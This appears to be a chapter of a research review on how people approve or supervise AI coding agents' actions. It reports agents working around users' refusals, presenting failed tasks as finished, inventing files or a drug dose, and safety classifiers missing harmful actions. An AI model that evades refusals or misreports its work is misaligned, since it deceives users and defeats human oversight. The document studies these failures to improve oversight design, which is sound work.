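With the best of the four approval screens in Hossain and colleagues' study, people refused about 76 percent of harmful requests. If each decision were independent, a user refusing at that rate would prevent the harm 76 percent of the time if the agent tried once, 58 percent if it tried twice and 44 percent if it tried three times. In practice, a user who has just refused something might be more suspicious of the next request, which would raise the last two figures, or more impatient, which would lower them. Many agents would also choose a harmless alternative after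 the first refusal.

In the worst case, an agent that has been refused permission tries again without asking. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It* refused several requests while debugging with Codex in a mode where it was supposed to ask for permission. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner concluded that it had worked around the refusals. This is one person's memory of one session, and the agent may have found a legitimate alternative. But the practitioner had no way to tell, which is itself a problem.

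Standing permissions make it easier for an agent to get around a refusal. A user may allow the agent to run any Python script without asking, then later refuse a command that prints the passwords file. If the agent then opens the file with a Python script, the user will not see a request.

Users can try to rule out an approach by typing an instruction, such as "don't do anything that needs my passwords." This takes more effort than clicking a button to refuse a single action, because they have to work out what they object to and put it into words. The model may also misread the instruction or lose track of it later in the job, and the surrounding software does not enforce it.

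Refusing even a single action can disrupt a busy user's work, because the agent is likely to come back soon with another proposal. Approving lets the agent carry on and the user return to other work, so a person who only wants the interruption to end has a reason to approve, whatever the request is.

The argument that people scrutinize requests more when refusing is easy is weak, because it holds for clumsy commands, where little is at stake, but mostly fails for harmful ones. A planted-action test could settle how much the ease of refusing matters by having the agent stop after a refusal for some participants and propose an alternative for others.

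### Stepping in instead of approving

Despite the interruptions, people seem to want some say while an agent is working. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou and colleagues treated confirmation as a scheduling problem, in which the designer decides when during a long task the agent should check with the user. Their 48 participants preferred intermediate checks to confirming only at the end. An early mistake can spread through later steps and force the user to start again, so a check in the middle can save a lot of work.

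People's preference for intermediate checks is encouraging for designers who want to keep users involved, but it doesn't show that people would catch harmful actions at these checks. The comparison is also a weak guide to today's coding agents, which often stop many times during a job, because a user who prefers a few intermediate checks to none may still dislike fifty. Zhou and colleagues chose the alternative without intermediate checks because it was the dominant approach in the agents they had reviewed.

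Sixty-five percent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues also wanted the agent to stop before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted it to stop when their instructions were ambiguous. Interrupting the user about ambiguous instructions makes sense even if no action is dangerous, because only the user knows what they meant.

With experience, many users seem to move from approving each action to stepping in when something looks wrong. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a February 2026 Anthropic study cited by Wu and colleagues, drew on records from millions of Claude Code sessions. The study found that experienced users allowed automatic approval more often than new users, but also interrupted the agent more often.

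Experienced users may still be supervising, but in a better way. Instead of judging dozens of commands one at a time, they watch the overall direction of the work and step in when it goes wrong. This would fit evidence from aviation that people who delegate details can keep a good view of the whole. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers may be shifting their attention from approval to monitoring, but they offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

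Other explanations for the increase in interruptions are at least as plausible. Users who approve actions by hand can stop an agent by refusing its next request, but users who have turned on automatic approval can only interrupt it. Some of the added interruptions may therefore be corrections that users would once have made by refusing a request. Experienced users may also give their agents longer and harder jobs, in which more goes wrong. And people who found agents impossible to supervise may have given up on them before becoming experienced.

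Developers who delegate more do not seem to make up for it by taking more care elsewhere. Wu and colleagues compared how much autonomy developers gave agents in 11 kinds of work with how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who gave more autonomy also approved without close review more often, and there was no sign that they used more safeguards, such as limiting what the agent could access. The autonomy ratings differed much more between developers than between kinds of work, which suggests that personal habit matters more than the stakes of the task, although some of the differences could reflect the projects people work on.

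Interrupting an agent also requires the user to be watching, and many people turn on automatic approval so they don't have to watch. Interrupting works best on mistakes that take several steps to develop. A user watching the invoice agent might have seen it copy raw rows into `report.csv` and stopped it before it sent the file, but a command that deletes a folder can finish before anyone has time to interrupt.

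## When the agent words its own request

Users who have lost track of an agent's work rely on its approval request to learn what is happening. But the agent may have written part of that request, and it can't go ahead unless they approve.

### Three authors of one request

The text of an approval request can come from three sources. The agent's software supplies the name of the tool being called and the arguments. The tool's supplier provides a description of what the tool does, written before the user's task began. The agent's model generates an explanation of why this step is needed now.

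Suppose someone asks an agent to prepare a newsletter, and the agent asks to call a tool named `submit_draft` with the file `june.html`. The supplier's description is "Sends a draft to the newsletter service," and the agent's explanation is "Save the draft so you can review it." But the service emails every submitted draft to all subscribers. The tool name and filename are accurate but don't reveal this, the description omits it, and the explanation is wrong. Nobody has lied, since the model probably based its explanation on the supplier's description.

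Designers disagree about whom to distrust. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for agents. Ten guard against a well-meaning agent that makes mistakes or is misled. Only six guard against tool suppliers, and some of the others explicitly trust them.

The record is the most reliable of the three, but only if the software displays the same call that it runs. Anthropic's test with planted commands deliberately made the two differ, and a faulty product could do so by accident. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking the arguments again if they change after the user has reviewed them.

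The argument that agent-written requests weaken scrutiny depends on three claims: the agent has an interest in approval, fluent reasons raise acceptance whether or not they are informative, and the reviewer has no independent account of the action. If all three are true, every request gives a tired reviewer a ready-made reason to approve it.

### Whether agents misreport their work

Even if an agent has no desires, its training can favor text that wins approval without deserving it, because developers train models partly on people's judgments of their answers. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models with this kind of feedback and then asked people to check the models' answers under a time limit. People accepted wrong answers more often when the models had been trained this way, although the training had not made the models better at the tasks.

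That experiment tested answers to questions, not reports of work done. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested whether agents tell users when a task has failed. They gave agents based on 11 models 200 tasks, such as reading a file and answering a question about it, and arranged for something to go wrong in each. Their definition of deception compares two judgments of the same task:

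Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*)

Here *g* is the user's goal, *R* is the agent's final report, and *τ* is the full record of what the agent did. The function Φ is 1 if the goal appears to have been achieved and 0 if not. Deception therefore means the report implies success while the record shows failure. The definition does not require intent, so it also covers an agent that leaves out an error message.

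| What went wrong | What the agent did | Average of 11 models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file could not be opened | Answered without reporting this | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacked the information needed | Answered without reporting this | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file could not be opened, but a similar one could | Used the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading | Did not report the failed download | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
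| The agent had no tool for downloading | Made up a file in place of the download | 22.3% | 5–42.5% |
| The file did not exist online | Did not report the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |
| The file did not exist online | Made up a file in place of the download | 45.0% | 0–70% |

In one case, an agent searched for a drug's dose and found none, according to its log. It then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. The researchers were lenient about invented content, counting an agent as honest if its answer or the file contained any hint that the content was not real.

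The researchers chose tasks that agents could not complete as instructed, so these percentages are not everyday rates. They used GPT-5, one of the models tested, to judge the results. Developers have since released many newer models. The researchers examined final reports, not approval requests, but an agent that makes up a file might next ask to send "the downloaded report" to a client. As in the invoice example, only the earlier history would show that the agent had written the file itself.

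Developers can reduce misreporting. GPT-5 reported every failed download when the file did not exist, and Guo and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI had taken specific measures against deception. But when the download tool was missing, GPT-5 did not report 72.5 percent of failures. Telling three other models not to guess and to report problems cut their misreporting rates from 64–83 percent to 25–50 percent.

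Many tasks also required a multiple-choice answer or another fixed format. When the researchers dropped that requirement, the rate at which the same three models failed to report problems fell by 22 to 40 points. An approval request usually gives the agent one short line for its explanation, so the agent may similarly leave out doubts and failures.

Agents have an interest in approval in a limited sense. The agents tested in 2025 often presented failed work as finished, but this is only indirect evidence about how they word requests for permission.

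### Reasons in phone permission requests

Phone apps are a better precedent than browser warnings for text written by someone with a stake in the user's decision. When an app asks for access to a phone's camera or location, its developer can add a reason, and the developer benefits if the user agrees. In a 2014 survey by Joshua Tan and colleagues, smartphone users were more likely to approve such requests when they included an explanation.

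Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation Beats Context*, tested reasons and timing together by having 473 people use interactive mock-ups of 30 Android apps. Each person received four permission requests, with or without a reason, either when the app opened or when they reached the feature that needed access. Each reason began "This app requires access to your" camera, contacts or other resource, and gave a purpose such as finding nearby bus stops. Participants then said whether they would grant the request.

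Giving a reason multiplied the odds of granting access by 2.73, and asking at the relevant moment multiplied them by 1.48. The researchers report the lowest and highest approval rates in the table, and the other two are calculated from their odds.

| When the app asked | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| When it opened | 74% | 89% |
| When the feature needed access | 81% | 92% |

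People who saw a reason also felt better informed and said they understood the purpose more clearly. But when the researchers asked them to recall the reason, only 49 percent of the answers were correct, and most of the rest were unrelated to the text. Reasons still raised approval among people who remembered at least one, so inattention doesn't explain the effect.

Many participants also misidentified who had written the reason. While 57 percent knew it came from the app's developer, who wanted their approval, 37 percent attributed it to the phone's operating system, a neutral party. Elbitar and colleagues suggest putting the app's name before the reason, as in "{App name} says." Users might similarly mistake an agent's explanation for the software's record if both appear in the same typeface.

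Higher approval isn't necessarily a bad result. The researchers had chosen sensible purposes for the apps, so some people may have said yes because they now understood a reasonable request. The study did not include deceptive apps, so it can't show whether reasons made people worse at refusing harmful requests.

A later experiment separated the information in a reason from its reassuring effect. In *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) showed 960 people four requests each, drawn from 320 wordings. Some wordings gave a specific purpose, such as scanning documents, while others said only that the app needed access to work correctly. Some added a sentence, such as a promise not to collect or transfer personal data outside the phone.

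| Change to the wording | Odds of granting access multiplied by | Clear effect on granting? |
|---|---|---|
| A specific purpose instead of a vague one | 1.12 | No |
| A promise not to collect or transfer data | 1.43 | Yes |
| A note that the user can change the decision later | 1.28 | Yes |
| A mention of the privacy policy, with no link | 1.07 | No |
| "We would like" instead of "is needed" | 0.71 | Yes |

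The promise raised approval more than any other change, although participants could not check it. Adding it to an otherwise vague request would raise the approval rate from about 64 to 72 percent, while adding a specific purpose would raise it only to about 66 percent. Mentioning the privacy policy made people feel better informed, even though it gave no information about the request.

A specific purpose may still have an effect too small for the experiment to detect. Every request in the experiment also gave a reason, so it can't repeat the comparison from 2021. But Elbitar and colleagues note that their result fits earlier research in which any explanation, meaningful or not, tended to raise approval.

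These findings moderately support the claim that giving a reason raises acceptance, whether or not the reason is informative. But about a third of people refused even with the promise, and the polite phrase "we would like" made people refuse more often. Participants also only imagined their choices and saw just four requests. Explanations might have less effect on someone who reads an agent's explanations all day and stops noticing them.

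An agent can write an assurance such as "this command is safe and only reads files" as easily as an app developer can. If developers trained agents on whether users approved their requests, the agents could learn to use such phrases even if nobody chose them deliberately.

### People working with a misleading agent

Li and colleagues tested how often people notice when an agent's work is misleading. They asked 303 people to complete three tasks each, such as choosing a job candidate or replying to email, with a simulated agent. In every task the agent produced a misleading result or did something the user had not asked for. The tutorial encouraged participants to concentrate on their tasks. Afterward, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

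The researchers also compared three kinds of warning.

| Warning | All participants | Technical professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% noticed | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% noticed | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| A dialog that interrupted when the output was suspicious | 25.0% noticed | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Three quarters of people reported nothing unusual even when a dialog stopped their work at the right moment. Among those who saw only the opening notice, just 2.7 percent correctly described what was wrong.

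The exact percentages are uncertain because the paper's numbers don't fully agree. It describes three groups of about 100 people but reports results for groups of 183, 60 and 60. Elsewhere it reports that 85 of the 303 participants, or 28 percent, noticed a problem. The lower percentages may be shares of tasks, not people. By any of these counts, most people missed the problem. The study also had no comparison group with an honest agent, so some people who reported something unusual may have been guessing or repeating what a warning had suggested.

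Technical professionals noticed problems less often, which the researchers call an "expert's paradox." They suggest that experts focus on the quality of an agent's output and overlook how the agent produced it. The differences are only three or four percentage points, and the groups are small enough that chance could explain them. The evidence on education is stronger. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed problems 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 10.7 percent for everyone else. Technical knowledge evidently didn't protect people much, but the study doesn't establish that it made them worse at noticing problems.

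Skepticism might instead explain why some people noticed problems, but the evidence is mixed. Those who noticed a problem had started with slightly less trust in AI than those who didn't (3.68 out of 5, compared with 3.96). Yet when the researchers split everyone into high-trust and low-trust groups, both groups noticed problems about 8 percent of the time. People who distrusted the agent's answers during the tasks noticed problems 23 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the others, but noticing a problem may have caused their distrust.

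More people noticed problems when the warnings were stronger, but among those who still noticed nothing, the reminders and dialogs often increased trust in the agent. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety." These participants apparently took the warning as a sign that someone was looking after their security. An approval request could have the same effect, since users may assume that a product designed carefully enough to ask for approval also checks the action first.

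Participants had independent information because they could open the résumés, emails and other materials themselves. One student admitted checking only the first few items and trusting the agent once those matched. The interrupting dialog helped most when checking was easy. It raised the share who noticed a problem from 6 to 40 percent for a cover letter and from 10 to 50 percent for a web search, but only from 8 to 15 percent for a travel booking, where people had to compare several options.

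Readers therefore sometimes have an account of the request besides the agent's own. They are less likely to have one when judging the request requires inspecting a script or reconstructing earlier steps. People can often do these checks, but rarely do.

### What an honest explanation adds

An agent can explain why an action is part of the user's task, which a browser warning cannot do. A command to delete a folder of libraries may alarm a programmer until the agent explains that two of the libraries conflict. An explanation can also reveal a misunderstanding. If the agent writes that it is deleting old backups because the user asked it to free disk space, a user who only wanted to know how much space was left can stop it.

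In phone experiments, Elbitar and colleagues asked people to rate how clearly they understood why an app wanted access, on a seven-point scale. Giving a reason raised the rating by 0.93 points when the app asked on opening, but by 0.56 points when it asked at the moment it needed access. This suggests that reasons help more when people have less context of their own. A user who returns to a job at step 40 will probably also benefit a great deal from an explanation, but has the least knowledge to check it with.

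Most explanations are also likely to be honest, because most of an agent's work goes well. Under the definition Guo and colleagues use, an agent can't be deceptive about a task it has completed. Suppose an agent fails at 5 percent of its tasks and presents 62.5 percent of those failures as successes. It would misreport about 3 tasks in 100, and about 97 percent of its claims of success would be true.

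One error in about 30 reports is a good record for a colleague, but a user who finds so few errors may reasonably decide that checking isn't worth the time. People learn to ignore warnings after repeated false alarms, and they can learn in the same way to stop checking an agent's reports after many accurate ones. They would then have good reason to believe a misleading explanation.

Even a well-meant explanation provides little evidence that an action is safe. The model that chose a harmful command by mistake also writes the reason for it, so its explanation will usually contain the same mistake. An agent that has confused two folders will describe the deletion as removing temporary files. The value of any piece of text depends on how much more often it accompanies harmless actions than harmful ones. Let *b* be the share of requests that are harmful, *t* the share of harmful requests that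 come with the text, and *s* the share of harmless requests that do. Then:

chance that a request with this text is harmful = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*s*)

Suppose, as an invented example, that 0.5 percent of requests are harmful. If the agent gives a reassuring explanation for 95 percent of harmful requests and 99 percent of harmless ones, reading it lowers the chance that a request is harmful only from 0.50 to 0.48 percent. Suppose also that the software's record shows a recipient outside the company for 80 percent of harmful requests and 5 percent of harmless ones. Seeing such a recipient raises the chance to about 7 percent, so it is much better evidence than the explanation.

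An agent's reasons are therefore more useful for steering its work than for catching dangerous actions. They help users notice when the agent has misunderstood them, and misunderstanding is the most common reason developers give for stepping in. But users who treat an explanation as a safety check are relying on the same agent judgment they are supposed to be checking.

### Facts written by trusted software

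One remedy is to let the agent explain its purpose but have separate software write the facts on which the decision depends. Hossain and colleagues built a system of this kind to support the organized approval screen in their four-screen study. Its software works in several steps:

1. A recorder stores every call the agent makes, with its actual arguments and effects. It ignores the agent's description of what it did.
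2. A tracker records where each file came from. When the agent writes a new file after reading others, the new file inherits the history of all of them, even if the agent used only some of their content. A file of totals would therefore carry the history of the raw invoice rows.
3. Before an important action, the software works out the combined effect and compares it with the user's original instructions.
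4. It classifies the action as allowed, a violation, or unknown. The last category keeps missing evidence from looking like safety.

The organized screen shows the effect but not the classification, so the user still has to decide. The software doesn't call a language model while checking, so it doesn't replace one model's fluent account with another's.

Hossain and colleagues tested the software on 120 scripted violations and 120 harmless actions. It identified 107 of the violations, missed 7 and classified 6 as unknown, and it raised false alarms on 5 of the harmless actions. They then used the software to block violations and unknown cases without a human reviewer. One agent carried out unauthorized actions in 52 of 120 runs without the block and in 6 with it, while the number of harmless tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100.

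Removing parts of the system showed which facts mattered. Of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, the complete system caught 69. It caught 48 when it stopped tracking where files came from, and 30 when it stopped comparing actions with the user's instructions. Without that comparison, its false alarms also rose from 5 to 15 in 120. A general warning that an action involves sensitive data is a poor substitute for the restriction the user set.

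Trusted software can only report what it observes. If a tool runs on its supplier's servers, the software may record the call but not what happens afterward, so the user again depends on the supplier's description. In the newsletter example, a perfect record of the call to `submit_draft` would not show that the service emails every subscriber. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes a complete and trustworthy record, which real tools may not provide. When they removed part of the record and blocked every unknown case, one agent completed only 77 percent of its harmless tasks.

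Users must also trust the software's account instead of the agent's. This is an improvement if the software is more reliable and has no stake in the answer, but it can still miss a violation, and the screen would then look thoroughly checked. The software missed only 7 violations in the test, but users who have seen hundreds of accurate statements may be especially unlikely to question one of those. Some participants felt safer after warnings they did not act on, which suggests how this could happen.

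Users can check the software's statement against the linked evidence, but only if they open the links. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should include wrong or incomplete statements and measure whether people notice.

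## Which remedies from warning research carry over

Accurate information in an approval request helps only people who look at it. Researchers have tested many ways to make people look at security warnings, but each relies on a condition that approval requests may not meet.

### Delays and designs that draw attention

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested "attractors", which direct the eye to the part of a dialog that matters most for the decision. Some only changed the colors. Others disabled the risky button until the user had waited a few seconds, moved the mouse across the important text or retyped it. Users could cancel without doing any of this.

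In the first experiment, people recruited online thought they were reviewing games. One game's website seemed to need a Microsoft plugin, and people saw what looked like a Windows dialog for installing it. The publisher was listed as "Microsoft Corporation" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others. A useful design had to reduce installations from the fake publisher without discouraging installations from the genuine one. Each group had about 85 to 110 people.

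| Design | Installed from genuine publisher | Installed from fake publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 63% | 61% |
| Publisher's name in yellow on black | 65% | 39% |
| Mouse movement across the name | 56% | 36% |
| Moving highlight and five-second delay | 60% | 31% |
| Retyping the name | 60% | 32% |

People who saw the ordinary dialog installed software from the fake publisher about as often as from the real one. Most of the other designs roughly halved installations from the fake publisher, though the improvement from mouse movement alone was not statistically significant.

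The same team ran the experiment in which only 14 percent of people immediately noticed that the message in a familiar dialog had changed. The team also tested whether the designs still worked after that much repetition. Yellow and black text, which had done well when people saw it once, did no better than the ordinary dialog, at 15 percent. The figure was 58 percent for mouse movement, 59 percent for the highlight with a delay, and almost three quarters for retyping.

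In the follow-up study *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) varied how often people saw the dialog before it changed. Some designs lost part of their effect with repetition, but the two that made people interact with the text did not. However, the test lasted only minutes, and a person may use a coding agent for months.

These designs rely on the dialog having one decisive detail. The publisher's name was the only clue in the fake installation dialog, so the researchers knew what to draw attention to. Some approval requests also have such a detail. Retyping `/tmp` might help a programmer notice that it is not the project's own `./tmp`, and retyping an email address might reveal a wrong recipient. But `python3 setup.py` has no decisive detail, and retyping the auditor's address in the invoice example would only reassure the user that the file was going to the right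 person.

People can also notice the decisive detail and ignore it. Of the 31 people who retyped the fake publisher's name and installed the plugin anyway, 23 later picked the name out of a list. In pilot tests, people who installed software after noticing errors in the name often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

Delays and forced actions are also practical only when messages are rare enough that the added time is small. Requiring mouse movement still added three to four seconds per dialog after people had learned it, or 10 to 13 minutes a day for someone who answers 200 requests. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) report in *Replication* that retyping took longer and, unlike mouse movement, did not get faster with practice.

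Longer delays may put people off. In another of the 2013 experiments, a game asked for permission to store a cookie or, in the suspicious version, to read every file on the computer. A ten-second delay cut approvals of the suspicious request from 51 to 19 percent, but it also cut approvals of the harmless one from 57 to 24 percent. The delayed groups had fewer than 40 people each, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the delay seems to have made people abandon the game more than it made them think about the request.

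People who find an agent's requests tedious are unlikely to abandon the work, because they can turn the requests off. A forced delay on every request would therefore give them a strong reason to grant a standing permission. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues thought that retyping might suit decisions where a mistake would be especially serious. With an agent, it might suit deleting a production database or sending a client's records outside the company, as long as few other actions require it.

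Busse and colleagues tested a different incentive to pay attention, which was to make mistakes cost money. In their online study of 1,236 people, participants earned a small bonus each time they correctly clicked through a harmless dialog and lost the whole bonus if they clicked through one they should have heeded. People made fewer mistakes when money was at stake, and fewer still when the bonus was larger. They were also slightly more careful after a first loss, at least for a while. The researchers later paid everyone the maximum.

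This arrangement resembles work with an agent, where each approval brings a small gain but a rare one may do great harm. But the participants learned about their losses at once, whereas a programmer may never discover that an approved command copied a password. Designers could supply the missing feedback by planting fake harmful requests and telling users when they approve one, although this would add more requests.

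### Making the safe choice prominent

Browser designers have had more success making the safe choice easy than explaining the danger. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (*Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015) redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to help users understand it and to persuade more of them to turn back. They failed at the first aim, but nearly 30 percent more of all users chose to stay safe. They credit opinionated design, which makes the recommended choice attractive and the other choice unattractive.

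In slides about the project, Felt reports that 30.9 percent of users heeded the old warning and 58.3 percent heeded the successful redesign, with more than 4,500 people in each group. Only 32.1 percent heeded another new design. After Chrome adopted the successful redesign, the share of users heeding the warning rose from 37 to 62 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Browser security warning redesigned with partial success*.

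Making the safe choice more prominent works without the user's understanding, so the system has to be able to identify that choice. Turning back from a browser warning is safe, but an agent's software usually can't determine whether refusing an action is the better choice, so a prominent "refuse" button would discourage harmless and harmful actions alike.

Suppose such a button raised refusals by 27 percentage points, as the Chrome redesign did, and 0.5 percent of requests were harmful. Out of 10,000 requests, users would refuse about 14 more harmful ones and 2,700 more harmless ones, or roughly 200 needless refusals for each useful one. After many of these needless refusals, the agent would make another proposal. Users would soon learn to ignore the design's advice.

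Designers sometimes know of a safer option without knowing whether the proposed action is harmful. An agent could save an email as a draft instead of sending it, or move files to a recovery folder instead of deleting them. Yan suggests that a reversible action could go ahead after a short countdown, and that the user could cancel it during the countdown or undo it afterward. Making these options prominent would cause little inconvenience when the action was harmless, which is also why turning back works as the default for most websites.

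### Asking less often

Designers can reduce the number of approval requests even if the system can't tell which ones are dangerous. That should help with habituation and overload, but what the agent does without asking depends on how the requests are removed. Many users already remove requests by granting broad standing permissions.

Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of people who used Claude Code on the command line had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking, and that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed programs such as Python to run any script, which is nearly as broad. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users, in which case almost everyone with a rule had a very broad one, or only of users with rules, in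 which case about a quarter of all users had a very broad one.

Sixty-two percent of Claude Code users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that bypasses permission checks, and 25 percent of interactive sessions began in that mode. Some of these users may have worked in isolated environments, where running without checks is reasonable. But the figures mean that much of Claude Code's work had little or no human review before it ran, however carefully people read the requests they still received.

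People may also use standing permissions to dismiss requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), 16 people who use AI agents described their habits before an experiment. Thirteen said they used "Always Allow" to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The researchers recruited this small sample through university mailing lists and LinkedIn. In the experiment, the same people chose "Always Allow" in only 13.3 percent of their decisions with an ordinary permission screen. They may have been more patient with a few set tasks than they are at work.

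An ordinary standing permission is based on the assumption that later actions will be like the one the user approved. In an example from Li, Khabra and colleagues, an agent replying to a customer's question about a product needs to search files for a price, and the user clicks "Always Allow" to avoid being asked again. Later, without asking again, the agent uses the same tool to search the user's whole home directory and emails what it finds with another tool the user has already allowed.

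A research system called ConLeash offers narrower permissions, such as allowing searches only within the sales project's folder. It asks again when an action goes beyond the approved folder, recipient or type of effect. With ConLeash, participants chose "Always Allow" in 46.3 percent of decisions, and 41.9 percent of tool calls ran under permissions they had already given. People apparently want standing permissions and will accept narrow ones if offered. Narrow permissions also make the next request more informative, because it appears when something has changed.

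Users could also set their own rules before the agent starts work. In Yan's experiment, 35 of the 113 participants chose "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They then supervised the same simulated day as the other participants.

| Group | Average number of requests | Unrequested actions blocked |
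|---|---|---|
| Approved every action by hand | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Answered only requests passed on by a model | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Wrote their own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who wrote rules answered fewer requests than those who approved everything by hand, but they let more unrequested actions through. After adjustment for differences among the actions, the gap was 20.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 8.1 to 32.1. The gap between the rule writers and the model-screened group was less certain and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Because writing the rules took time, the rule writers did not reliably spend less time overall.

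The rules settled few decisions in advance. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask," 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow." Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The people who wrote rules approved 66.8 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, while those who approved everything by hand approved 40.3 percent. Part of this difference comes from selection, because people who were strict about private information could block it with "never", so they weren't asked about it. But selection can't explain why more unrequested actions ran overall. Participants may have felt that setting rules had already dealt with the danger, though Yan's study can't show this. About half of them (17 of 35) approved at least one action of a kind they had said before the task that the assistant should never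 take.

Another weakness is that Yan added people to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, to bring its size closer to the others. The gap was slightly larger among the people from the initial assignment, so the later additions probably did not cause it, but only 16 of those people had written rules.

Yan's broad categories may explain why people so often chose "ask." A rule against spending money would have blocked the ride to the airport that the user needed. But the assistant didn't need any of the private information it asked to read, and 23 of the 35 people still chose "ask" for it. They didn't know which requests were coming, so they had reason to wait and decide when each request came.

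People may find specific prohibitions easier to write. Li, Khabra and colleagues asked their 16 participants to state limits in their own words, such as never sending a particular tax form to anyone, and ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 limits. The researchers asked for a prohibition each time, so the result doesn't show how many people would write one unprompted. It does suggest that "never send this file" is a more useful rule than "ask me before sending anything," which only leads to another approval request.

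### Screening out harmless requests

Warning researchers also recommend reducing false alarms, which requires a way to detect danger. Browser developers can make their existing checks more accurate, but an ordinary approval request is not triggered by a check for danger.

Automated screening, such as Claude Code's auto mode, adds the missing check and lets an action run unless it looks harmful. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. OpenAI's Codex offers a similar mode called Auto-review.

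If only suspicious actions reached the user, an approval request would again be evidence of danger. The strength of that evidence depends on how accurate the screening is and how rare harmful actions are. Anthropic published error rates for the first stage of its classifier and for the complete system. The first stage, a fast filter, flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of harmful ones. The complete system, which reconsiders whatever the filter flags, flagged 0.4 percent of harmless actions and missed 17 percent of harmful ones. The table applies these rates to 10,000 actions, assuming a product sent every flagged action to the user.

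| Screen | Harmful share of all actions | Requests the user sees | Harmful share of those requests | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 10,000 | 0.5% | 0 |
| Fast filter | 0.5% | 892 | 5% | 3.3 |
| Complete system | 0.5% | 81 | 51% | 8.5 |
| Fast filter | 0.05% | 854 | 0.5% | 0.3 |
| Complete system | 0.05% | 44 | 9% | 0.9 |

If 0.5 percent of actions were harmful, the complete system would show the user 81 of the original 10,000 requests, and about half of those would concern real harm. Remedies for warnings would then make much more sense. A prominent "refuse" button would usually point to a reasonable choice, and a four-second delay on each request would take about five minutes in total, compared with 11 hours for all 10,000.

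As agents improve and harmful actions become rarer, a larger share of the requests that screening sends to the user are false alarms. If only 0.05 percent of actions are harmful, about nine in ten requests are false alarms even with the complete system, and users may again learn to dismiss them. The more cautious filter misses fewer harmful actions, but it sends the user ten to twenty times as many requests, which brings back much of the fatigue.

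Users also need to know why they are being asked. The requests shown to Yan's model-screened group were much more likely to concern an action the user hadn't asked for, yet this group approved such actions at least as often as the people who decided on every action. They saw the same neutral descriptions as everyone else, which didn't mention what the model had found suspicious.

A browser warning describes the problem the browser has detected. A screened request could do the same, for example by stating that the user asked for a summary but the file contains individual invoices. Trusted software, not the agent requesting approval, should write this reason, as it should other facts on which a decision depends.

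Even a clear approval request can protect users less than automatic blocking, because users will sometimes approve harmful actions. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and the complete system flags about 41 of them along with 40 harmless ones. If the system blocks every flagged action, only the 8 or 9 harmful actions it missed will run. If users decide instead, and refuse 76 percent of harmful requests, as people did with the best of the four approval screens in Hossain and colleagues' study, about 10 more harmful actions will run. But users would also allow about 34 of the 40 harmless actions.

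Anthropic's design mostly avoids asking the user for approval. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude is told why and instructed to find a safer approach instead of working around the block. So when an action is wrongly blocked, the agent usually makes one more attempt without interrupting the user. Claude does sometimes ask the user for permission to go ahead, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The method is less useful for actions that only the user can authorize, such as telling a client about a delay.

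Blocks seem to be uncommon in practice. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, reports that about 10 percent of sessions at the software company Gusto included one. That figure doesn't measure how often the classifier was right.

The main drawback of screening is that actions the screen misses run without anyone seeing them. Anthropic's 17 percent miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for cases of that kind could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) may not want the agent to overwrite the project's history. The user could settle that question at once, but doesn't get the chance because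 the classifier has already treated the action as authorized.

A screen can also miss actions that are dangerous only because they go beyond what the user approved earlier. Li, Khabra and colleagues replayed 50 work sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls, and counted 291 that exceeded an earlier approval. Auto mode stopped 6 of them and ConLeash detected 278. In one session, an agent with permission to work in one project later deleted a folder in another, and auto mode allowed the deletion as an ordinary operation on local files.

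This comparison favors ConLeash, because the researchers labeled the sessions using the definition of a limit that ConLeash enforces. They also acknowledge that auto mode is meant to stop dangerous actions, not to track what each approval covers, and many of the 291 were probably harmless. The two methods could work together, with a screen to check whether an action is dangerous and narrow standing permissions to identify actions that go beyond what the user agreed to.

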